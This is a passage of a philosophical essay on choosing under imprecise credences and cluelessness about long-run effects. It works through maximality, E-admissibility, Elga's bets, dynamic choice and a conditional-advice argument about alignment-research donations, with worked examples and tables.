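This always leaves at least one option from a finite set if and only if preferences satisfy a condition called Suzumura consistency: when each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is never better than the first. Bradley also proves that Strong Maximality and maximality permit exactly the same options when preferences are transitive. Rankings based on a credal set are transitive, so the two rules agree for someone whose only difficulty is imprecise credences. If two options have equal expected values on every member of the set, whatever dominates one also dominates the other, so the extra round of elimination removes nothing.

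Sami Petersen added the word "dynamic" to "strong maximality" in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which he wrote to defend Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that would not resist being shut down. The proposal relies on systems that can't compare some outcomes, and critics had argued that such systems would pursue dominated strategies. Under Petersen's rule, an agent first keeps the plans still available that are strongly maximal now. It then discards any that another plan dominated at an earlier point, even if that other plan is no longer available.

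In Elga's case, the rule first excludes "refuse both", which "take both" dominates. Suppose the person then refuses A. If only future outcomes mattered, she could take B or refuse it, because B's expected value ranges from −$7.50 to $10. But refusing B would complete the excluded plan, so the rule requires her to take B. If she had taken A, she could then take B or refuse it, since "take both" and "A only" were both undominated.

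Petersen distinguishes two ways in which such an agent might do badly. An agent is exploitable if its preferences force it into a sure loss. A stricter test is whether it ever accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when nothing compels it to. Elga's refuser isn't exploitable, since maximality allowed her to take the $5, but she fails the stricter test. Petersen proves that agents who follow his rule pass both tests. He proves it for an agent that looks ahead at each step and sets out on the plan it likes best, and for one that works backwards from its final choice, predicting what it would do at each point. Only the result for the agent that looks ahead needs the assumption that plans don't affect the probability of the information. Working backwards isn't enough by itself, though, because an agent that does so with Strong Maximality and no check on earlier dominance can still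 pass up a sure gain.

The proofs also assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and that its beliefs are precise. Petersen's agents find some outcomes incomparable because of their values, whereas a clueless person finds them incomparable because of her beliefs. This makes no difference for Elga's bets, because the agent learns nothing between the offers. The four plans therefore work like four fixed prizes, and only their ranking matters. When the agent does learn something along the way, Petersen's theorems don't directly cover someone with a credal set. The argument about rewriting a plan at *e* does cover her, but it shows only that she can keep to an undominated plan, and she may not want to.

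### Working out the plan again at every step

In the LessWrong discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, a commenter described Alice, who chooses her plan afresh at each step. She works out which plans are undominated, picks one by some further criterion and takes its next act. The commenter asked whether she could act inconsistently over time, and a defender of the approach agreed that she could. To prevent this, she also has to discard plans that were dominated from her earlier standpoint.

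Suppose Alice's further criterion is to bet as rarely as she can. Before the first offer, the undominated plans with the fewest bets are "A only" and "B only". She picks "B only" and refuses A, intending to take B. When the second offer comes, she applies her procedure again. Taking B and refusing it are both undominated, and refusing involves fewer bets, so she refuses and forgoes a certain $5, even though she followed her procedure correctly both times. Someone who prefers to avoid influencing the far future whenever she is permitted to is in the same position.

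Remembering the earlier ranking solves Alice's problem because both of her refusals actually happen. It helps less when information determines which choice she faces. Suppose Elga tosses a fair coin and offers only A if it lands heads and only B if it lands tails. Taking whichever bet he offers is worth $2.50 on every member (half of A plus half of B), so it dominates refusing whichever he offers. Now the coin lands heads, and Alice refuses A. Her refusal fits a plan that was undominated before the toss, "refuse A but take B", which is worth $5 on the member with credence 0.8. If the coin had landed tails and she had refused B, her refusal would have fit "take A but refuse B", which is worth $6.25 at credence 0.1.

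So each refusal passes the test of belonging to some undominated plan, even if Alice would have refused in either case. To rule out the dominated plan, she would have to decide before the toss what to do on heads and on tails, and then stick to it. Someone who saw only what she did could not tell whether she had. The same is true of someone who does nothing about the far future. Over a lifetime, she receives only one of the many sets of information she might have received, and whether her plan was dominated depends partly on what she would have done with the others.

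### Whether earlier selves bind later ones

The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that a person has any duty to make her choices fit her earlier preferences or intentions. On his time-slice view, what rationality requires of someone at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Her past opinions may be evidence for her now, as another person's might be, but they have no authority over her.

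Suppose Sally refuses A and her sister, who has the same credences and shares her money, refuses B. Together they have passed up $5, but if neither refusal was irrational on its own, the two together don't make either sister irrational. Hedden thinks of one person at two times in much the same way. A person can deliberate only about what she can decide now, and by the time Sally considers B, she can no longer choose to take both bets. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Elga says about Sally and still reject his conclusion. If Sally's two situations are alike in every respect she cares about, she may refuse B in both, and missing out on the $5 is unfortunate but doesn't count against any of her choices.

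The time-slice view explains why a bare requirement to keep one's plans seems arbitrary, but a person who has refused A still has reasons to consider that choice when deciding whether to refuse B. Petersen stresses that the backward-looking part of his rule only breaks ties among plans that are already acceptable, and never tells an agent to do something worse by its current preferences. When Alice can't compare taking B with refusing it, she still has to choose somehow. If she cares how much money she ends up with, a habit of choosing in a way that never forgoes a sure $5 serves her better than a habit of betting as rarely as possible. That is a good reason to adopt the first habit, but it doesn't show that she is irrational if she departs from it once. The defender in the LessWrong thread acknowledged this, saying that the extra step is for people who accept norms of rationality that link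 one time with another.

On Hedden's time-slice view, a person who abstains from influencing the far future needs to defend only her current act. If maximality permits each act when she faces it, she may abstain all her life, even if her acts together form a dominated plan. The exception is a plan she commits to in a single act. Suppose she sets up a foundation whose charter forbids its trustees ever to fund anything for the sake of the far future, whatever they learn. Signing the charter is one act, and its alternatives include signing charters with different rules. If one of those alternatives does better on every member of her credal set, maximality forbids her to sign the original charter, even on Hedden's view.

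If maximality applies to plans, she can go wrong even without a charter, because the rule forbids her plan to abstain whenever another available plan dominates it. On Elga's view the test is stricter, because with precise credences she may abstain only if no other plan has a higher expected value on her single probability function.

Elga's bets don't themselves count against abstaining from trying to influence the far future. Each bet is equivalent to a sure $2.50 plus an even-money bet of $12.50 on the weather. Someone who ignored the weather and considered only the sure part would take both bets and collect $5. Similarly, Ben, who works on animal welfare and never considers the distant future, might accept every project that does some immediate good, including projects whose long-run effects happen to offset one another. His plan would ignore the far future and could still dominate doing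 nothing. Showing that Ben's plan is also forbidden would require a case in which a person does better, on every member of her credal set, by letting her acts depend on what she learns about the long run.

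## The conditional-advice argument against never trying to influence the future

Lukas, the commenter who asked whether a clueless person's credences could permit a lifetime of abstaining, supported his doubts with a case of this kind. A woman's friend is about to give $1,000 to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he asks for her advice. If she says nothing, he gives the $1,000. If she calls it a good cause, he gives $2,000, and if she calls it a bad one, he gives nothing. She has a week to look into it, and she thinks she is equally likely to find something that makes the donation look very slightly better or very slightly worse.

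Whatever she finds, she will still be clueless about the donation, because a slight consideration can't settle a question on which the members of her credal set are so far apart. So maximality will permit her to say "good", to say "bad" or to say nothing. But Lukas noticed that her plan may still matter. If she says "good" after a positive finding and "bad" after a negative one, the friend still gives $1,000 on average. Her plan only moves $1,000 from the situation where the evidence came out worse to the one where it came out better. That might be an improvement according to every member of her credal set, although neither fixed answer is.

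### The donation in numbers

The only numbers Lukas gave were the donations and the even odds. The calculations in this section, including the general test later on, are original to this report.

Suppose a dollar for alignment research is worth *m* + *d* after a positive finding and *m* − *d* after a negative one, counting all its consequences. The members of the credal set disagree about *m*, and *d* is the small difference that the finding makes. Let *m* be 10 on one member and −10 on another, and let *d* be 0.1 on both. After a positive finding, a dollar is worth 10.1 on the first member and −9.9 on the second. After a negative finding, it is worth 9.9 and −10.1. The adviser can say three things after each finding, so she has nine plans. Their expected gains over complete silence are these:

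| After a positive finding | After a negative finding | Gain if *m* = 10 | Gain if *m* = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | "Good" | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| "Good" | Silence | 5,050 | −4,950 |
| "Good" | "Bad" | 100 | 100 |
| Silence | "Good" | 4,950 | −5,050 |
| Silence | Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | "Bad" | −4,950 | 5,050 |
| "Bad" | "Good" | −100 | −100 |
| "Bad" | Silence | −5,050 | 4,950 |
| "Bad" | "Bad" | −10,000 | 10,000 |

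The plan of following the finding beats complete silence by 100 on both members, so maximality forbids complete silence. It also forbids the three plans on which she speaks more favourably after the worse finding. The other five plans are permissible, and two of them involve silence after one finding. So if she says nothing after a negative finding, she may still be following a permissible plan, provided she would have said "good" after a positive one. Whether she has to decide that in advance and stick to it depends on the questions about commitment that Elga's bets raised.

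Two of the permitted plans, always saying "good" and always saying "bad", ignore the finding. They are permitted because each already keeps the donation at one of its limits. Someone who always says "good" can't get the friend to give more when the news is better, because he is already giving the most he will give. Someone who stays silent could still raise or lower the donation. For the same reason, the argument can count against Dan, who gives a fixed sum to asteroid defence every year whatever he learns, if he could give either more or less.

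Now let *r* be the probability of a positive finding. Following the finding adds $1,000 worth *m* + *d* per dollar with probability *r*, and removes $1,000 worth *m* − *d* per dollar with probability 1 − *r*. The gain over silence is therefore

1000 · [*r*(*m* + *d*) − (1 − *r*)(*m* − *d*)] = 1000 · [(2*r* − 1)*m* + *d*].

The term with *m* is the value of any change in the expected size of the donation. When *r* is exactly 1/2, the expected size doesn't change and the term disappears. The gain is then 1000*d*, even if *m* is a million on one member and minus a million on another. Surprisingly, the disagreement that leaves the adviser clueless about every answer she might give has no effect on the comparison between following the finding and saying nothing.

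### When the odds are imprecise too

In the same discussion, someone asked whether the argument survives if the adviser's credences about what she will find are also imprecise. If the odds are uneven but precise, she can adjust the amounts, if the friend will follow more detailed advice. With a 60 per cent chance of a positive finding, she could ask him to give $400 more after a positive finding and $600 less after a negative one. The expected donation is still $1,000, and the gain over saying nothing is 48 whatever *m* is.

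With imprecise odds, if the amounts depend on the finding, the expected donation can't be the same on every member. If *r* is 0.49 on a member where *m* is 10, following the finding cuts the expected donation by $20. On that member the loss is worth 200, while moving money towards the better news is still worth only 100, so she does 100 worse than if she had said nothing.

It takes very little imprecision to do this. Suppose *m* may be 10 or −10 and *r* may fall anywhere in a range centred on 1/2, whichever value *m* has. If *d* is 0.1, following the finding beats silence on every member only if the whole range lies strictly between 0.495 and 0.505. In general, *r* must differ from 1/2 by less than *d*/(2|*m*|). Few people could claim to know the chance of a favourable finding about alignment research to within half a percentage point. Lukas's findings are also supposed to be tiny compared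 with the background disagreement, so the tolerance is tiny too.

But the loss occurred on a member on which funding is valuable and yet bad news about it is more likely than good news. If *r* is at least 1/2 wherever *m* is positive and at most 1/2 wherever *m* is negative, then (2*r* − 1)*m* is never negative, and following the finding gains at least 1000*d* on every member, even if *r* ranges very widely. *r* and *m* are naturally related in this way when the finding is evidence about whether funding is good, because someone who thinks that funding is good should expect good news.

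### A signal that is right 60 per cent of the time

Suppose each dollar of funding is worth either +1 or −1, and the adviser has no idea which. Her credence that it is worth +1 ranges from 0 to 1. She will receive a favourable or unfavourable signal. Every probability function in her credal set assigns the signal a 60 per cent chance of being right, whether funding is good or bad.

If funding is good, following the signal adds a dollar with probability 0.6 and removes one with probability 0.4, for a gain of 0.2. If funding is bad, following it removes a harmful dollar with probability 0.6 and adds one with probability 0.4, which is again a gain of 0.2. Since the gain is the same in both cases, it doesn't depend on how likely each case is:

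| Credence that funding is good | Chance of a favourable signal | Value of a dollar after a favourable signal | Value of a dollar after an unfavourable signal | Gain from following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The chance of a favourable signal ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, which is twenty times as wide as the range the donation example could tolerate, yet following the signal is still better than silence on every member. The signal doesn't have to change any credences for this to hold. It leaves credences of 0 and 1 as they were, so the value of a dollar still ranges from −1 to 1 afterwards. Following the signal is better on both of those members for the same reason that two people in a dispute, each certain of being right, can agree to an arbitrator, since each expects the arbitrator to decide for them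 more often than not.

The argument fails if the members disagree about whether the signal is right more than half the time. If the signal is right with probability *s*, following it gains 2*s* − 1. The members needn't agree on 60 per cent, since a range from 51 to 90 per cent would still give a gain on all of them. But if the range runs from 45 to 60 per cent, the gain runs from −0.1 to 0.2, and following the signal no longer beats silence.

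A biased signal can also be good enough if the members agree about the bias. Imagine an evaluator who praises 90 per cent of good projects and 70 per cent of bad ones. Adding $1,000 after praise and removing $1,000 after criticism would do expected harm according to a member that assigns probability 1 to the project being bad, because the evaluator praises most bad projects. Suppose instead that the adviser has the friend add only $200 after praise and still remove $1,000 after criticism. Her expected gain is then 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80 if the project is good, and 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 200 = 160 if it is bad. As long as the members agree on the rates of praise for good and bad projects, and the two rates differ, some pair of amounts will have a higher expected value than silence according to every member.

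So the argument requires a source of evidence about total consequences that does better than chance on every member of the credal set, but it doesn't require anyone to know whether funding does good. Lewis, who defends acting on best guesses, thinks people's hunches meet that standard, while DiGiovanni sees no direct evidence that they do. Both could be describing the same 60 per cent signal, with Lewis confident that *s* is above one half and DiGiovanni thinking it could reasonably be above or below that.

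### A general test

These examples apply a test that works for any finite number of findings. Suppose that influence requires no sacrifice and that the adviser can push in either direction after each finding, by any amount up to some limit. Each member of her credal set then has a list with one number for each finding, which is the value of one unit of influence after that finding multiplied by the finding's probability. In the donation example, where each finding has a probability of 1/2, the member with *m* = 10 has the list (5.05, 4.95) and the member with *m* = −10 has the list (−4.95, −5.05).

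A plan can also be written as a list of the amounts she would push after each finding. Its expected value on a member is the sum of the products of matching entries in the plan's list and the member's list. The plan "push up by one after a positive finding and down by one after a negative one" is (1, −1), and its value on the first member is 5.05 − 4.95 = 0.1 for each dollar moved. Abstaining is the list of zeros, so its value is zero on every member.

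The convex hull of the members' lists is the set of all weighted averages of those lists. Some plan dominates abstaining if and only if the convex hull does not contain the list of zeros.

One half of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose some weighted average of the members' lists is all zeros. Then the same weighted average of any plan's values on those members is also zero. An average of positive numbers is positive, so no plan has a positive value on all of those members.

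For the other half, suppose the hull does not contain the list of zeros. Each list can be treated as a point in space, with the list of zeros as the origin. If the set of lists is finite, or at least closed and bounded, the hull has a point nearest to the origin. The whole hull then lies on the far side of the flat surface that passes through this point at right angles to the line from the origin. The point's coordinates, scaled down if necessary to stay within the limits, therefore give a plan that has positive value on every member's list. In the donation example, the nearest point is (0.05, −0.05), which is the plan of following the finding. If the friend will only accept "good" or "bad", the adviser can get intermediate amounts on average by rolling a die to decide whether to speak.

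| Case | Lists | Is the list of zeros in the hull? |
|---|---|---|
| Donation, *r* = 0.5 | (5.05, 4.95) and (−4.95, −5.05) | No |
| Donation, adding *r* = 0.49 with *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.51 with *m* = −10 | The two above, (4.949, 5.049) and (−5.049, −4.949) | Yes, with equal weights |
| Signal right 60 per cent of the time | From (−0.4, −0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) | No |
| Signal right 60 or 40 per cent of the time, credence 0.5 that funding is good | (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) | Yes, with equal weights |

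The second row gives a stronger result than the earlier calculation with *r* = 0.49, which showed only that one plan is not better than silence. The test shows that no plan is better than silence, whatever amounts the adviser chooses.

Lukas suspected that the argument works when people don't know how to add up the considerations (imprecision about the balance) and fails when they can't tell which way a given consideration points (imprecision about direction). The last two rows of the table support this, but the second row is an exception to the first half of his conjecture. In that row, the positive finding is good news by the same amount on every member, but slight differences in its probability across members still make silence permissible.

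The test also explains why a plan to abstain for a whole life is harder to defend than abstaining once. Suppose a person will get a thousand findings over her lifetime, and the members of her credal set differ on which way 999 of them point. If the remaining one is a signal with a 60 per cent chance of being right according to every member, and she can act on it in either direction without giving anything up, she can follow it and ignore the rest. This is better than never acting on any of them. New findings can rule out a plan to abstain, but they can never make a forbidden one permitted. This gives some support to Lukas's feeling that the number of plans matters, although having many plans doesn't by itself supply such a signal.

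The argument also assumes that she can push in either direction. Suppose the friend gives nothing unless she speaks, so that her advice can only add money. In the 60 per cent example, one member has a credence of 0 that funding is good. On that member, every added dollar does harm after either signal, so no plan for adding money beats silence. When influence works in only one direction, one such member is enough to make abstaining permissible. Lukas's friend has a default of $1,000 that can go up or down, which is convenient for the example, but many people give nothing to such causes.

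### Ignoring data about a policy

Econometricians study a closely related problem. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) consider a policymaker who sees some data and then decides what share of a population will get a new policy. In their running example, the data are estimates of the policy's effect in other countries. She assumes that the difference in effect between any two countries is at most a fixed multiple of how dissimilar the countries are. If the true effects abroad are close to zero, even knowing them exactly wouldn't tell her whether the policy would help or harm at home.

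They prove that if the data leave the direction open in this way for a whole range of possible effects abroad, and the errors in the estimates are normally distributed, then no decision rule is dominated. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on average in every possible state of the world and better in some. So she may adopt the policy when the estimates are bad and reject it when they are good, or ignore the estimates altogether.

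Their proof uses the disagreement about direction. Suppose that, for some set of effects abroad, one rule leads to wider adoption on average than another. The policy could still do harm at home given those effects, and then the first rule is worse. If the first rule leads to narrower adoption, it is worse when the policy helps at home. So a rule that is never worse than another must lead to exactly the same average adoption throughout the range of such effects. When the errors are normal, this requires the two rules to respond in the same way to practically all data.

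Montiel Olea and colleagues find this surprising because the result is so different when the data measure the effect at home. In that case, by a classic result, every other rule is dominated by a threshold rule, which adopts the policy for everyone if the estimate is above a certain threshold and for nobody otherwise. Giving the policy to half the population regardless of the data is therefore dominated. Always adopting it and never adopting it are not, since the threshold can be infinitely low or infinitely high. Likewise, in the donation table, silence is dominated but the two fixed answers on either side of it are not.

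Their theorem applies to someone whose credal set includes, for each possible state of the world, a member that is certain of that state. That is about as wide as a set can be, and with a narrower one it might be impermissible to ignore the data. The theorem also depends on how the errors are distributed. They give an example where the error in a foreign estimate is never larger than 1 and the effect at home is always within 1 of the effect abroad. If the estimate is above 2, the effect abroad must be above 1, so the policy must help at home. Giving the policy to half the population regardless of the estimate is then worse than giving it to everyone if the estimate is above 2, to nobody if it is below −2, and to half the population if it is in between. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so no estimate can show for certain whether the policy helps or harms at home.

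### The side effects of finding out

The argument so far compares an adviser who follows what she learns with one who learns the same things and keeps quiet. A defender of the essay by Clifton and DiGiovanni granted Lukas, for the sake of argument, that the first adviser does better. But a person who abstains could have skipped the research and spent the week on something else, such as improving the lives of animals now on farms. The research itself would have distant effects, as would the work for animals, and which effects are better may depend on which member of her credal set we use to evaluate them.

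Suppose the side effects of the research are worth anything from −5,000 to 5,000, compared with her other use of the week. Doing the research and following the finding is then worth between −4,900 and 5,100 more than never looking into the question. Maximality therefore permits her not to look. It still forbids her to look and then say nothing, because that plan has the same side effects without the gain of 100. Of the three people who might be said to avoid influencing the far future, Chloe is the most exposed to this argument, because she spends years studying which policies would make it go best and never uses the answer. Ben, who spends his time on his hens, can reply that he never looked into the question.

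*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* discusses DiGiovanni's example of how finding out could do harm. Someone spends her free time thinking about whether some project would hold up against unknown effects, when she would otherwise have thought about virtue ethics. As a result, different strategies occur to her later, and she tries something worse than what she would have done. The essay objects that learning carries this kind of risk in every field, and nobody concludes that learning about medicine or engineering is no better than doing nothing. The objection is reasonable, but in medicine the benefit of knowing more is usually large and visible compared with the occasional side effect, while Lukas's adviser gains only 100 on a question where the members are 20,000 apart.

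One way to avoid the objection is to replace the week of work with five seconds spent looking up the verdict of a newly published report, as a later commenter did. The verdict is either favourable or unfavourable and slightly informative, but the adviser will still be clueless about alignment research once she has read it. A delay of five seconds will have enormous consequences, like the delay from helping an old woman across the road, but the adviser has no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. If these possibilities cancel out in expectation, then looking up the verdict and ignoring it is exactly as good as not looking it up, and following the verdict is better than either.

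Before the adviser reads the verdict, the plan of following it, whether or not it is favourable, is better than the plan of staying silent. Once she has read a favourable verdict, saying "good" is incomparable with silence. The commenter at first thought these claims contradicted each other, and took this as proof that imprecise credences lead to a contradiction, but later accepted that they are consistent because they apply at different times. The commenter also conceded that side effects that cancel exactly are more plausible in theory than in practice.

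DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects cancel out. Not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is different from expecting them to balance exactly, and he notes that learning of a new possible consequence would upset any such balance. His argument seems too strict for a single five-second glance at a report, since it is hard to name any consideration that bears on the glance at all. It is more plausible for a lifelong habit of looking up such reports, which would gradually change what a person thinks about and whom she talks to.

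People learn a good deal without doing any research. Someone who reads a newspaper learns things about AI whether she wants to or not, and Lukas's argument applies to what she does with that information. The defender replied that the argument then affects only what she should say when somebody asks for a recommendation, and gives her no reason to change what she works on the rest of the time. That is a small concession for Ben, but it gives up most of what Ada wanted to defend, because she says nothing whenever anyone asks her which causes matter for the far future.

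### Findings that leave the direction open

The defender's other reply applies even if information is free. When the friend gives more to alignment research, her money has many effects besides increasing that research. The adviser should think her plan better only if the finding is good news about all the effects taken together. The defender said this condition seems especially hard to meet.

This bar is slightly lower than it sounds. Further effects that the finding has no bearing on belong in *m*, not *d*. When a positive finding has a probability of exactly 1/2, *m* drops out of the calculation, so it doesn't matter how large those effects are or how little anyone knows about them. The finding only has to improve something else while leaving them unchanged.

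But a lot of evidence isn't like that. Suppose the adviser learns how competent the research group is. A competent group will have larger effects, so if those effects are good on some members of the credal set and bad on others, its competence will be too. Let a dollar be worth 11 after a positive finding and 9 after a negative one on the first member, and −11 and −9 on the second. With even odds, following the finding gains 1,000 on the first member and loses 1,000 on the second. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the lists (5.5, 4.5) and (−5.5, −4.5). Their average is (0, 0), so no plan for using the finding beats silence. The same is true of evidence that a project is cheap, well run, or likely to achieve its aims. Much of what people can learn about a charity in a week, or read in a report, is evidence of this kind.

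The adviser needs evidence about the direction of the project's total effect, and DiGiovanni's point about unknown effects matters more here. If learning of one consequence should also change her view of the consequences she hasn't thought of, and it is unclear by how much or in which direction, then few findings leave her other estimates unchanged. A finding that is worth 0.1 by itself may be worth anything from −0.2 to 0.4 after that revision. He and Lukas therefore disagree about how often a finding is good news on every member after the revision. Lukas needs this to happen at least once. Lukas's case looks strongest when the finding is one more result on a familiar question, since such a result gives her little reason to rethink what she might be missing, and weakest when the finding is a consideration that nobody had thought of before.

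DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to strategies meant to let people act on considerations they aren't yet aware of. He says that being able to respond later doesn't help if the strategy's impact is still very plausibly dominated by "off-target effects".

Asked whether humans would always be clueless, DiGiovanni replied in August 2026 that with a lot more evidence and better models of the cosmos, people could plausibly compare some actions, although getting there seemed really hard. An abstaining plan also has to specify what to do if that happens. Suppose every member assigns some positive probability, however small, to a finding after which influence in a certain direction does good on all of them, and that acting on it would require no sacrifice. A person can then adopt the plan "abstain unless that finding turns up, and act on it if it does". On every member, this plan is better than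 abstaining whatever she learns. The two plans might never lead to different behaviour in her lifetime, and the difference in expected value might be minute, but under maximality the size of the difference doesn't matter if it has the same sign on every member.

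## Options that are best on no credence in the set

An abstaining plan can pass the test of maximality even if no member of the credal set ranks it above all the alternatives. It passes if, for each alternative, some member ranks abstaining above it. Some decision theorists would forbid such a plan because the person following it can't point to one reasonable opinion on which it is the best available.

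### Maximality and E-admissibility

An option is somewhere-optimal if it has the highest expected value, alone or tied, on at least one member of the credal set, and nowhere-optimal if it has the highest on none. E-admissibility permits an option if and only if it is somewhere-optimal. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) traces E-admissibility to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi and compares it with maximality.

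Maximality permits every somewhere-optimal option, because nothing can beat an option on the member where it does best. If there are only two options, the rules agree. With three or more they can come apart. Troffaes imagines a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7, and six bets on it. Three of them are enough to see the difference:

| Bet | Chance of heads 0.28 | Chance of heads 0.4 | Chance of heads 0.7 |
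|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 4 on tails, nothing on heads | 2.88 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Pays 3 on heads, 2 on tails | 2.28 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Pays 2.35 either way | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The sure 2.35 is worth more than the second bet if the chance of heads is 0.28, and more than the first bet if the chance is 0.7. Neither of these bets dominates it, and none of the other three does, so maximality permits it. But whatever the chance of heads, one of the first two bets is worth at least 2.4. The sure payment is therefore nowhere-optimal, and E-admissibility forbids it.

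Like maximality, E-admissibility gives less guidance the wider the credal set is, but it starts from a higher standard.

### One life for certain

Elliott Thornley built his prize-winning essay on cluelessness around a case with the same structure. Let X be a claim about which someone is so clueless that her credences in it run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. The expected numbers of lives saved are these:

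| Option | Credence in X 0.005 | Credence in X 0.5 | Credence in X 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Saving one life for certain beats the first gamble at one end of her range of credences and the second gamble at the other, so maximality permits it. Yet on every credence in the range, one of the gambles is worth at least 50 lives in expectation. Thornley thinks that if only the consequences matter, it is wrong to choose the certain option.

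If she also has a fair coin, she can flip it and take the first gamble on heads and the second on tails. This has an expected value of 50 lives on every credence in the set, because any change in credence lowers one gamble's expected value by as much as it raises the other's. The flip dominates the sure life, so when the flip is available, maximality forbids the sure life too. Thornley cites a 1961 remark by Howard Raiffa about an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Nobody can say how likely a guess of "red" is to be right, but a guess made by tossing a coin has an even chance of being right whatever the urn contains.

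The example also works with less extreme ignorance. If her credences ran only from 0.3 to 0.7, each gamble would be worth between 30 and 70 lives, and saving 40 lives for sure would be in the same position as saving one life for sure was before.

### Why some lottery always wins

A mixed option is a lottery over options. According to a lemma in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce 1984), a strategy in a finite game is a best response to some belief about the other players if and only if no mixed strategy does better against everything they might do. Battigalli (2026) says in *Justifiability and Dominance* that Pearce was the last to discover this result, not the first. Abraham Wald had found a related theorem in statistics in the 1940s.

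For credal sets, Pearce's lemma implies that each nowhere-optimal option is dominated by some mixed option, provided there are finitely many options and the credal set is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so one that contains credences of 0.69, 0.699, 0.6999 and so on also contains 0.7. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, but a reasonable credal set need not be convex. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the lemma to infinitely many strategies as long as they form a compact set, such as all sums of money from $0 to $100 inclusive.

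Battigalli's proof is easiest to follow as a contest between a critic and a defender of the sure life. The critic picks a lottery over the options, and the defender picks a member of the credal set. The critic's score is the lottery's expected lives minus the sure life's, calculated using the member the defender picked.

Suppose the defender moves first and picks a credence from the set. Since the sure life is nowhere-optimal, the critic can answer every member with an option that does better on it. The defender's least bad choice is a credence of 0.5, where the critic's best option beats the sure life by 49. Now suppose the critic moves first and names one lottery, and the defender can reply with any member. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of moves doesn't affect the score when both sides can average their choices. So some lottery must beat the sure life by at least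 49 on every member, and the coin flip is that lottery.

In the biased coin example, the defender of the sure 2.35 would pick a chance of heads of 0.4, where the critic's best alternative is worth 0.05 more. The matching lottery takes the first bet with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. Its expected value is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

The other direction is simpler. If an option is best on some credence in the set, then no alternative has higher expected value on that credence, and, as Troffaes points out, neither does any lottery over the alternatives. So no lottery can dominate that option. If a person's credal set is convex and she can run lotteries with any odds, maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit exactly the same options.

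### From arithmetic to a rule

According to DiGiovanni's argument, a person may prefer one act to another only if she has reason to expect that an ideal reasoner would too. Thornley adds three principles. Under Dissent, she has no such reason if even one credence in her set ranks the second act above the first. Under Unanimity, she has such a reason if the first act dominates the second. Under Justification, having such a reason is enough to justify the preference.

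Unanimity, Justification and Pearce's lemma together imply that for every nowhere-optimal act, there is some lottery that the agent would be justified in preferring to it. So a single nowhere-optimal act would refute DiGiovanni's conclusion that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other because of its total consequences. But if an act is the only best one on some credence in the set, every alternative does worse on that credence, and so does every lottery that gives the alternatives any chance. By Dissent, the agent then can't be justified in preferring anything to that act.

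Thornley proposes a rule that forbids nowhere-optimal acts and permits any act that is uniquely best on some credence function in the set. To find such an act, a person can ask what credences she would give if forced to name numbers, and work out which act does best on them. If several tie, she can shift a credence slightly, say from 80 to 79.999 per cent, until one is best. Thornley concludes that clueless people end up almost back where they began, picking a probability function and maximizing expected value.

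A commenter objected that the resemblance is superficial, since a precise believer must use the same probability function for every decision, while Thornley's chooser can switch. Thornley agreed that he might have overstated the resemblance. In Elga's bets, refusing the first bet is uniquely best at a credence in rain of 0.8, and refusing the second is uniquely best at 0.1, so a person who applies the rule to one bet at a time can switch credences and refuse both. If she applies the rule to plans, it forbids refusing both, because no credence makes that plan best.

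Picking at random among the permitted acts can also go wrong. Suppose the sure option saves 60 lives instead of one. It is then uniquely best for credences between 0.4 and 0.6, while one gamble is uniquely best below that range and the other above it, so the rule permits all three. But tossing a coin to choose between the two gambles has an expected value of 50 lives on every credence in the set, which is worse than the sure 60.

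The same commenter doubted that a lottery nobody has thought of can make an act wrong. Thornley admits that the lottery that beats a given act might randomize over so many acts that a person could know it exists but be unable to work out what it is. He replies with a case in which someone is choosing between A and B, neither of which dominates the other. She remembers that when she faced this choice before, she found a third option, C, that dominated B but not A. She can't remember what C was, yet it still seems wrong to choose B. The commenter shared this intuition but not the assumption that C is still available to her. The objection does little to defend an abstaining plan when the better alternative is as easy to describe as "follow the finding".

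### Five dollars, give or take a cent

Whether the rule forbids anything in real life depends on whether people can recognize nowhere-optimal acts. Thornley's example is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. The donation is somewhere-optimal only if ideal reflection on a person's present evidence could lead her to think it her best option. She could also give $4.99 or $5.01, so she would have to think $5 better than either. Thornley doubts that reflection alone could convince her of this. She would need to believe in something like a threshold at exactly $5, so that $4.99 would fall short and the extra cent in $5.01 would be wasted. He calls this comparison the "flanking variants" test and suggests using it on other acts.

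One reader found a gap in this test. An act is nowhere-optimal only if, on every credence in the set, some other act is better. The test shows at most that donating $5 is never strictly better than donating either $4.99 or $5.01. If a cent makes no difference on some credence, all three donations are equally good there, and $5 may be tied for best.

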